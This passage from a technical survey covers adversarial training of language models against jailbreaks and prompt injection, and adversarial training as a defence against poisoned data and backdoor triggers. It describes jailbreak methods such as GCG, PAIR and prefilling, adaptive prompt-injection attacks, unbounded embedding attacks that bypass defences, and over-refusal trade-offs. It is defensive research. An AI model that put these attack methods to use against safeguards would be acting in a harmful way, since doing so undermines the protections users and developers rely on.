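No experiment described here shows that the order of perturbations helps a language model when computation and tuning are equal. Some papers recommend a gradual increase anyway. *PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (2025) lists it among the remedies for adversarial training's weaknesses, but cites general papers on curriculum learning in support. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) includes a baseline that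 perturbs embeddings at every training step, with a fixed radius and number of steps. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces WARDEN, which leaves the attack unchanged but gives difficult adversarial examples more weight, which is closer to the opposite of starting with easy ones.

The most positive recent result concerns the order of training examples, with no perturbations. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained three chatbots to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. They called a pair of answers easy if the untrained chatbot's own reply was more similar to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training ran in three stages of increasing difficulty. Within each stage of $T$ steps, the share of pairs available at step $t$ was

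$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1 - c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2},$$

where $c_0$ is the share available at the start. If $c_0$ is close to zero, half of the pairs are available after a quarter of the stage, and the remaining, harder half arrives more slowly.

Across five jailbreak attacks, which try to make a chatbot give harmful answers, the attack success rate was 16.5 percentage points lower than with standard training. Two of the chatbots were trained for the same number of steps as in standard training and the third for fewer, so extra computation can't explain the gain. But Kumar and colleagues also changed the penalty. Standard training penalises the chatbot for moving away from a fixed reference model, while they replaced the reference with the latest version of the chatbot after each stage. This lets the chatbot change more overall, so the 16.5-point drop combines the effects of the training order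 and the looser restraint.

Other controlled tests give less support to curricula. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports that, on deductive reasoning problems, a curriculum had no consistent advantage over random order with a fixed budget. This held across several datasets, model families and training methods. Choosing which examples to include has clearer effects. In *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), training only on the hardest adversarial examples lowered accuracy on a visual test by more than four points, and a balanced range of difficulty worked best. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training on the hardest half of a set of adversarial prompts with training on a random half. Neither was better overall, because the half that made the model safer also made it refuse more harmless requests.

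## Continuous adversarial training of generative language models

Almost all the models discussed so far choose a label or score a text. A generative language model writes its answer one token at a time and can write nearly anything. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to bypass these refusals with jailbreaks. In continuous adversarial training, engineers perturb the embeddings of harmful requests while training the chatbot to refuse those requests.

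### Harmful answers instead of wrong labels

A word-substitution attack on a classifier must preserve the meaning of the text, or the right label may change, but a jailbreak doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the original prompt. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a safe model avoids harmful output whatever prompt it receives. Even if the attacker adds text or rewords the request completely, the model should still refuse.

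But a chatbot that refuses every request also resists every jailbreak, though it is useless. The digit classifiers trained at very large radii failed similarly by giving every image the same answer. An attack success rate therefore means little without a measure of how well the chatbot still handles harmless requests.

Most of the tests below apply a few automated attacks to harmful requests from a collection called HarmBench. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to the request. AutoDAN searches for longer jailbreak prompts, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. A separate model usually judges whether the answer is harmful.

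### Towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer

An earlier method, R2D2, trained a chatbot on strings found by GCG. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, kept its objective but replaced the written strings with perturbed embeddings. Each training example contains a harmful request $x$, a safe answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most probable:

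$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every token } i} \; \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x + \delta).$$

Unlike the radius of Miyato and colleagues, this one applies to each token separately, so a longer request allows a larger total perturbation. For the models with seven billion parameters, $\epsilon$ was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length, and the search took ten gradient steps. Training then minimises three losses:

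$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward loss}} \; + \; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{away loss}}\Big] \; + \; \mathbb{E}_{(x_u,y_u)}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility loss}}\Big].$$

The toward loss makes the refusal more probable under the perturbation, and the away loss makes the harmful answer less probable. The utility loss comes from ordinary conversations without perturbations, with seven for every harmful request. The search for a perturbation directly raises only the away loss. Xhonneux and colleagues considered a second perturbation that would make the refusal as improbable as possible, but left it for later work because of the extra computation.

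The away loss has no lower bound, since the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. In early experiments this loss dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. The team therefore clamped the toward and away losses once they fell below set thresholds.

Perturbing embeddings takes far less computation than R2D2. R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to find one adversarial example, while the embedding search needs 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used about 166 million passes, roughly 700 times as many as the 234,000 used by continuous adversarial training. One update of a seven-billion-parameter model took 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with continuous adversarial training.

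### CAPO: a preference with a fixed margin

The same team's second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model being trained, $p_\theta$, with the original model, $p_{\theta_0}$, and measures how far the preference for the safe answer has shifted:

$$h = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y \mid x)}.$$

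The loss is $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, from the alignment method identity preference optimisation. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. If the original model assigns the harmful answer twice the probability of the refusal, the new model should make the refusal $e^2/2 \approx 3.7$ times as probable as the harmful answer, even under the perturbation. The loss rises again if $h$ goes past 2, so training does not keep pushing the probability of the harmful answer towards zero. This keeps the new model closer to the original and makes it less likely to refuse everything.

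In these formulas, the original model receives the clean request and the new model receives the perturbed one. Giving both models the perturbed request made training unstable. Xhonneux and colleagues suspect that the original model's probabilities on clean requests are roughly the right standard for the safe answer.

### The first results

The table shows attack success rates on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column shows the share of 40 harmless requests that were answered. These requests, such as "Tell me a story", are all phrased as commands, like those in HarmBench.

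| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
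| Continuous adversarial training | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

Training with embedding perturbations clearly protected these models against written attacks, including GCG, which adds tokens. The scoring models of Tamber and colleagues, also trained with embedding perturbations, stayed vulnerable to inserted text. But PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, still succeeded 40% of the time against Phi-3-Mini and 77.5% of the time against Mistral-7B. CAPO removed this weakness in Phi-3-Mini.

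Fine-tuning with the CAPO loss but no perturbations changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, down for Gemma and up for Phi-3-Mini. The perturbations therefore cause the improvement, though this experiment doesn't show whether random noise would have done as well. A single gradient step cut GCG's success rate against Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for ten steps, but reduced the model's usefulness slightly more.

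Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under an embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and suggested that the faster embedding attack could replace GCG as a test. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from about four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO.

An embedding attack with no limit on the perturbation could still get a harmful answer from every model tested. The team ran this check to make sure that training had not just hidden the useful gradients. The result also means that an attacker who has a model's weights and can feed it vectors instead of text can bypass the defence.

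Multiple-choice benchmarks can overstate a chatbot's usefulness because researchers often run them without the chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's, and a chatbot may refuse far less without it. The model trained with R2D2 scored well on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests in the chat format. In that format it also refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. Another chatbot, Zephyr-7B, refused 217 of them after continuous adversarial training and none in its original form. The models trained with either method seemed to have learned to refuse blunt commands, and they answered both harmful and harmless requests more often when the requests were phrased politely.

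### Searching in the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation from the embeddings to the hidden activations, the numbers that the layers pass to one another. If $f$ stands for the layers before the perturbation and $g$ for those after it, training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\, y\big)\big].$$

Earlier in 2024, Casper and colleagues used an untargeted search, which chooses $\delta$ to raise the loss on the desired answer $y$. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a targeted search, which chooses $\delta$ to lower the loss on a harmful answer $\hat y$. Untargeted training worked about as well as targeted training under some attacks and much worse under others.

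The argument for perturbing hidden layers is that they represent more abstract features than single words do, so one perturbation might correspond to many related prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly suppresses a model's harmful abilities without removing them. Perturbing the activations might reactivate these abilities so that training can act on them.

They perturbed four layers spread evenly through the network, each with its own radius, because this worked better than perturbing one. They perturbed only the activations at prompt tokens, since the safe and harmful answers contain different tokens. The next table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three runs. Refusal training uses the toward and away losses without perturbations. Prefilling attacks supply the beginning of the answer, and many-shot attacks use very long prompts.

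| Test | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and hidden-layer perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

Much of the improvement under prefilling and GCG came from refusal training alone, but the perturbations roughly halved the remaining successful attacks under prefilling and nearly eliminated them under GCG. Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, and only the perturbed version improved on the original. The third column combines embedding and hidden-layer perturbations, and the Llama-3 tests include no version with embedding perturbations alone, so they don't show how much the hidden-layer perturbations add.

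The automatic judge sometimes counted harmless answers as harmful, so the true success rates may be lower. But Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand, and they report that the results depend on the choice of layers, radius and data. The method can also help remove planted backdoors.

### MixAT: moving the centre of the ball

A small ball around a request contains only slight changes to its embeddings, and a thorough rewording can lie far outside it. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts the ball around a reworded request. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewordings, the search covers

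$$\big\{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\big\}.$$

The rewordings come from PAP, a collection of 40 persuasive styles that a language model can apply quickly. Half of the training batches use reworded requests and half use the originals, with embedding perturbations added to both. A simpler alternative trains on either an unperturbed rewording or a perturbed original.

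Different attacks often succeed on different requests, so Dékány and colleagues also measured the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of seven tests, including the plain request. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to catch models that refuse too readily. Such a model might refuse to explain how to "kill", or stop, a computer program.

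| Model and training | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Written rewordings only | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Either rewording or perturbation | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
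| MixAT with some GCG examples | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 82.5% | 70.0% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 72.5% | 5.0% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| Written rewordings only | 50.0% | 67.5% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| MixAT | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| MixAT with some GCG examples | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 46.8% |

Training on embedding perturbations protects well against GCG, which adds tokens to a request, but poorly against PAIR, which rewrites the request. Training on rewordings does the reverse. Alternating between the two removes most of both weaknesses. Combining them in the same example helps a little more on Zephyr-7B, but the difference between 22.5% and 15.0% is only three requests out of 40.

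The rewordings added little to the cost of training. Training Zephyr-7B cost an estimated \$11 with MixAT, \$20 with continuous adversarial training, which ran for more steps, and \$192 with R2D2. Including GCG examples raised MixAT's cost to \$80. However, the team had to keep generating new training attacks as the model changed. When it generated them all in advance against the original Llama-3-8B, at least one test attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests, compared with 25% when it generated them during training.

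Over-refusal is the main weakness. After MixAT, Qwen2.5-14B went from answering nearly every harmless request on XSTest to answering two in five, though its MMLU score fell only from 77.7% to 75.6%. Continuous adversarial training alone was not much better, with the four models tested answering between 42% and 52% of XSTest requests. The simple harmless requests used in 2024 mostly did not reveal this problem, as Qwen2.5-14B still answered 90% of them after MixAT.

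Latent adversarial training did worse on the same tests than on the original ones. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the published Llama-3-8B model, and on 67.5% against the version Dékány and colleagues retrained with the public code. The published model answered 63.6% of XSTest requests.

Engineers can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. In these experiments, adversarial training updated LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that can be multiplied by a constant. For the MixAT version of Zephyr-7B, a constant between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, and values above 1 caused more refusals.

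### A theory based on linear regression

In these experiments, training on vectors that match no text protected models against attacks made of text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offered the first theoretical explanation. Their model is a single attention layer without the softmax, preceded by an embedding matrix $W$. Its prompt consists of $N$ solved examples and a question:

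$$(x_1, y_1), \; \dots, \; (x_N, y_N), \; x_q, \qquad y_i = w_\tau^{\top} x_i.$$

Each prompt has its own hidden rule $w_\tau$, and the model must work out the answer $w_\tau^\top x_q$ from the prompt's examples. This setting, called in-context learning, is a common simplification of how a language model uses its prompt.

During training, the adversary shifts the embedding $W x_i$ of every example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the adversary instead shifts the last $M$ raw inputs $x_i$ by up to $\rho$ each, in imitation of a string added to the end of a request. Fu and Wang could not solve the training problem exactly, so they solved one with a larger, simpler loss. For the resulting model, the expected loss under the test attack is at most

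$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{\big(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\big)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1).$$

Here $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much $W$ stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The fraction falls as the training radius $\epsilon$ grows, even though the test attack changes the raw inputs and not the embeddings. Fu and Wang take this to explain why continuous adversarial training works.

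The case with one number per example shows what the radius does. Suppose the inputs have variance 1, the prompt is long and the embedding multiplies each input by $w$. Their solution then gives the correct prediction multiplied by

$$\frac{w^2}{w^2 + \epsilon^2}.$$

With $w = 1$, a radius of 1 halves every prediction and a radius of 3 cuts it to a tenth. The influence of an attacker who alters some examples shrinks by the same factor. But the smaller predictions are also wrong on clean prompts. The average clean loss rises from 0 to 0.125 at radius 1 and 0.405 at radius 3, and as the radius grows it approaches 0.5, the loss from always predicting zero. The $\mathcal{O}(1)$ term in the general bound covers this error and remains however large $\epsilon$ becomes. This model becomes robust by responding less to the prompt, which is at least reminiscent of over-refusal in chatbots.

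The bound also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If every singular value doubles along with $\epsilon$, the fraction stays the same. In the one-number case, the lowest possible training loss for a given $w$ is proportional to $\epsilon^2/(w^2+\epsilon^2)$, so training can lower the loss by increasing $w$. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings in 2016 to prevent this. The theorem therefore shows a benefit from a larger radius only if the embedding matrix does not grow in proportion.

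A bigger difficulty is that the theory assumes continuous raw inputs. An input change of length $\rho$ moves the embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value, so a ball of that radius around the embedding covers every such change. Real tokens can't change slightly, and a reworded request may have a different number of them. The theory leaves out this difference between vectors and words, which is what made the method's success surprising. It also doesn't model refusals or harmful answers, because its attacker only tries to cause a large error. The theory explains well how training on perturbed embeddings can protect against changes made before the embedding layer, but not why a chatbot trained this way refuses requests containing a string it has never seen.

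### The regularised version on six models

The bound suggests avoiding both very large singular values, which increase the numerator, and very small ones, which reduce the denominator. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on their spread to the training loss:

$$\beta \sum_{i=1}^{d} \big(\sigma_i - \bar\sigma\big)^2,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is their mean. They tested the result on 100 harmful requests with six attacks, trying each jailbreak prompt five times. Usefulness is a win rate, the share of ordinary instructions on which a judge model preferred the chatbot's answer to that of an older model, Davinci003, with a correction for length.

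| Model | GCG: original | Continuous | Regularised | Win rate: original | Continuous | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
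| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Continuous adversarial training greatly reduced GCG's success on most models but lowered every win rate, Mistral-7B's by 75 points. The regularised version kept much more of Vicuna-7B's usefulness but was somewhat less robust, with PAIR's success rate rising from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it led to more robustness against GCG but slightly less usefulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate was 16 points lower, robustness to GCG was one point higher, and another attack, BEAST, succeeded twice as often. Fu and Wang's conclusion that their version gives a better trade-off holds for some of the six models but not for Llama-3.1-8B.

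The comparison also confounds the penalty on singular values with the weight of the adversarial losses, which was 0.5 in the plain version and 0.1 in the regularised one. The smaller weight makes the ordinary conversations count for more, which could preserve usefulness even without the penalty. The team varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1.0 on two models and found no clear trend, which they attribute to the way their optimiser rescales gradients. They report no run with $\beta = 0$ and the lower weight, which would isolate the effect of the penalty.

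These experiments don't test the theory's main prediction either, because the radius was 0.05 throughout. Xhonneux and colleagues did vary the radius for Gemma. They report in the main text that larger radii made the model more robust and less useful, as the theory would suggest, but they describe the opposite trend in the appendix.

### Giving the hardest requests more weight

Continuous adversarial training averages its losses over all the harmful requests in a batch, so a few requests that still get through may have little influence. WARDEN, the method of *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (May 2026), instead minimises the average under the least favourable weighting $Q$ within a set KL divergence of equal weights. This turns out to weight each example in proportion to

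$$\exp\!\left(\frac{L_i}{\lambda + \kappa}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is its adversarial loss, $\kappa$ is a small constant for stability and $\lambda$ controls how uneven the weights are. Suppose four requests have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. If $\lambda + \kappa$ is 10, the hardest request gets 29% of the weight, not far from an equal share. If it is 1, the hardest gets 71%. In the better version of WARDEN, the best $\lambda$ is computed afresh for every batch.

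This version, applied to CAPO on Mistral-7B, lowered the average success rate of four tests from 44.1% to 20.6% and left usefulness almost unchanged. The rate was 53.6% with a fixed $\lambda$. Letting the weights become too uneven also made the model less robust, probably because a few extreme examples then dominated training.

The same emphasis led to refusals on other models. WARDEN reduced attack success on Zephyr-7B with CAPO from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. One version for Llama-3-8B stopped every attack but answered 65% of harmless requests, down from 100%. The results were better with MixAT. On Llama-3-8B, attack success fell from 3.1% to 1.3%, and the share of harmless requests answered rose from 90% to 100%.

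The four tests used direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They did not include PAIR, the attack that had exposed the weakness of embedding perturbations, so the low rates may not hold for rewritten requests. WARDEN changes only the weights, so it can't add kinds of requests that the training data lacks.

### Requests missing from the training data

Hu and colleagues focus on that lack. Models that resist elaborate optimised attacks may still answer a harmful request if someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. Hu and colleagues separate two sources of error. One is failing to find the worst perturbation around each training request, which a better inner maximisation reduces. The other, which it does not reduce, is training on requests that don't represent what people might write.

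Their remedy, distributional adversarial training, starts from the harmful answers and uses a diffusion language model to generate varied requests that fit them. Diffusion language models suit this task because they learn requests and answers jointly and can fill in either part. The team generated 1,000 requests for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 most effective, which gave 1,600 requests in total. They then ran continuous adversarial training on these requests with no perturbation radius, so only the number of steps limited the search, as in FreeLB++.

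If the loss never exceeds $M$ in absolute value and the total variation distance between the distributions of generated and real requests is at most $\eta$, the expected losses on the two differ by at most $2M\eta$. This bound motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works, because nobody can measure $\eta$ for all the harmful requests that people might write. Hu and colleagues report substantially greater robustness than earlier methods. Like MixAT, their method uses varied text to cover large changes of wording and embedding perturbations to cover small ones.

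### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A defence can look strong because the test attacks were prepared without knowledge of it. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads for its user. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier model-level defence, but attacks that adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time.

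Chen and colleagues trained against adaptive attacks written in text, choosing the strongest of up to 240 attempts for each example. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against their version of Qwen3.6-27B and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. They found no noticeable loss of usefulness on nine benchmarks.

Like CAPO, the loss used by Chen and colleagues compares the new model's behaviour on the attacked input with the original model's behaviour on the clean input. Xhonneux and colleagues made this choice because the alternative was unstable. Chen and colleagues argue that an ideal model would respond to an attacked input as the original model responds to the clean one, so the original model's behaviour under attack is the wrong standard. In their tests, using the clean input for the original model instead of the attacked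 one cut attack success by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The argument applies less well to jailbreaks, because the original model may already give a harmful answer to the clean request.

Training against prompt injection also avoids much of the conflict between robustness and usefulness. The right response to an injected instruction is to ignore it and finish the user's task, so training never rewards a model for refusing every request. This probably helps explain why models kept much more of their usefulness than in the jailbreak experiments.

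## Why robustness to changed inputs does not undo poisoned training data

Adversarial training treats the training labels as correct and trains the model to keep its answer stable near each training input. An attacker who tampers with the data can exploit both. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger phrase to some negative film reviews and labels them positive. Around each of these reviews, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation that makes "positive" least probable, and training then makes "positive" more probable there. The model learns to give the attacker's answer both on the poisoned review and throughout a ball around it.

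Reviews containing the trigger usually lie outside the perturbation ball around any clean review, so perturbing clean reviews doesn't produce them. Training therefore has no examples that would correct the model's response to the trigger.

### A linear example

A linear classifier might have an input feature, $t$, that is 5 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. If $t$ has weight $v$, the trigger adds $5v$ to the logit. If $v = 1$ and the other words in a poisoned review contribute −2, the logit is 3 and the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95.

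A perturbation that changes each number by up to 0.5 can lower $t$ only to 4.5, which removes at most $0.5v$ from the logit. Ignoring changes to the other numbers, the logit falls to 2.5. Because the attacker labelled this review positive, the fall increases the training loss, and training can reduce that loss by increasing $v$. A weight of 1.11 brings the logit back to 3, so adversarial training has made the backdoor slightly stronger.

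A trigger of size 0.3 has the opposite result. For a positive weight and a perturbation radius $\epsilon$, the trigger's worst-case contribution to the logit is

$$(t - \epsilon)\,v,$$

which is $-0.2v$ when $t = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The perturbation more than cancels the trigger. A positive weight now raises the loss even on the poisoned reviews, so training pushes it towards zero.

Training on clean reviews also penalizes the weight on $t$, since a perturbation can move their $t$ from 0 to 0.5. A large enough radius may therefore suppress a trigger that lies outside the ball, but it will also suppress many genuine features. A deep network can avoid this penalty by responding only to large values of $t$. With a radius of 0.5, $t$ stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for clean reviews and between 4.5 and 5.5 for triggered ones, so a threshold of 2 separates them. The ranges overlap only if the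 trigger is no larger than 1, twice the radius.

A defender can therefore rely on adversarial training only when the tampering fits inside the set of perturbations used in training.

### Small changes with correct labels

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved a guarantee for tampering that does fit. Their attacker moves each training input by at most $\epsilon$ and leaves its correct label in place, hoping to make the finished model inaccurate on ordinary inputs. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the original data and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ the tampered data, every model satisfies

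$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, \hat x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The left side is the ordinary loss on clean data, and the right side is what adversarial training on the tampered data minimises. The proof depends on distance being the same in both directions. If the attacker moves an input from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.7, 0.6)$, a distance of 0.5, the original point is also within 0.5 of the tampered one. The inner maximisation therefore includes the original point, so the loss at that point can't exceed the maximum.

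The guarantee fails if the defender's radius is smaller than the attacker's, and the bound becomes loose if it is much larger. In practice, a radius smaller than the attacker's was often enough. When the attacker's $\ell_2$ radius was 0.5, the defender's best radius was about 0.4 against patterns shared by all images of a class, 0.25 against changes made separately for each image, and 0.1 against random patterns.

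The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs after training on clean or tampered ones, with a max-norm radius of 8/255. Friendly adversarial training stops each search soon after the model makes a mistake.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training | Friendly adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% | 87.43% |
| Each image shifted towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% | 86.05% |
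| One misleading pattern per class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% | 84.39% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% | 87.78% |

A random pattern contains no information about what an image shows, yet the ordinary network relied on it so heavily that its accuracy on clean images fell to chance. Adversarial training removed nearly all the damage, while random noise removed little.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, got a similar result but judged it less favourably. They used adversarial examples as training data. For example, a picture of a dog, still labelled "dog", might contain faint features that a network associates with cats. A network trained on such pictures learns to associate those cat features with the label "dog" and then misclassifies clean pictures of cats. Accuracy fell from 94.56% to about 7%, and adversarial training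 raised it to 83.01%. The best other defence they tried, clipping the gradients and adding noise to them, reached 24.61%.

Fowl and colleagues concluded that no defence effectively recovered the lost accuracy. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy when the data has not been poisoned. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, the same type of network reached 85.18% after adversarial training on clean images, so the poison may account for only about two of the 11 or 12 points lost. The loss from adversarial training can be much larger on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a larger network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

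Another limitation of the guarantee is that training may fail to make the right side of the inequality small. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this. It leaves the labels correct but mixes the features of different classes so thoroughly that even adversarial training learns little from the examples. The inequality also covers only the model's accuracy on clean inputs, not wrong labels or a trigger that the attacker adds after training.

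### Matching the perturbations to the trigger

A perturbation set has a shape as well as a size, as Tao and colleagues demonstrated on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. Both halves indicate the correct label, but ordinary networks use only the digit because it is easier to learn. When the team replaced the digits with random ones, one network's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 49.1%, about chance for two classes.

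Earlier researchers tried adversarial training on these images with a radius of 0.3 for every pixel, and it did not help. Tao and colleagues instead let the perturbation change the digit completely but not touch the photograph. This forced the network to use the photograph, and it scored 91.2% with random digits. But they had to know which half of the image was misleading, and a defender facing an unknown trigger does not have that information.

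In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) poisoned CIFAR-10 with several backdoors, including a small checkerboard patch and a faint picture blended over the whole image. They then compared adversarial training on small changes in pixel values with spatial adversarial training, which distorts shapes by moving pixels slightly.

With the patch as trigger, an ordinary network classified 94.82% of clean images correctly, and the backdoor attack succeeded 100% of the time. Adversarial training with changes of up to 12/255 in pixel values lowered clean accuracy to about 80% and left the attack success rate at 100%. Spatial adversarial training reduced the success rate to 3.03%, and clean accuracy was 84.21%. A patch can change a pixel from black to white, which is far more than the permitted change in value, but a slight distortion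 destroys the patch's pattern.

The blended picture gave the reverse result. Adversarial training with changes of 4/255 in pixel values cut its success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, while spatial adversarial training left it at about 80%. Random perturbations were much less effective against both triggers. For example, random distortions left the patch with a success rate of 44.98% at nearly the same clean accuracy as spatial adversarial training.

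Two of the results show that adversarial training can suppress a trigger that its perturbations do not match exactly. The journal version of Gao and colleagues' paper gives the blended picture's opacity as 10%, so the picture could change a pixel by as much as 25/255, six times the radius that suppressed it. When they raised the radius to 16/255, adversarial training on pixel values also suppressed the patch, although clean accuracy fell to about 70%. The clean images may explain both results, because training on perturbed versions of them penalises reliance on any pattern that a perturbation can partly imitate, and the penalty grows with the radius.

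A defender rarely knows what the trigger looks like, so Gao and colleagues used what they called composite adversarial training, which combines pixel changes with distortions. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, it cut the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also lowered average clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 75.89% to 56.18%. They also designed an attack to defeat adversarial training, and it failed. However, that attack succeeded at most 48.68% of the time even against ordinary training, so its failure is weak evidence that a better attack would fail too.

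### A trade-off and the reply to it

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu reported that adversarial training makes backdoor attacks more effective. They added a small patch to images of one class and kept the correct labels. The patched images made up 5% of the training set. They measured how often the patch made the network assign other images to that class.

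| Image collection | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 93.4% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
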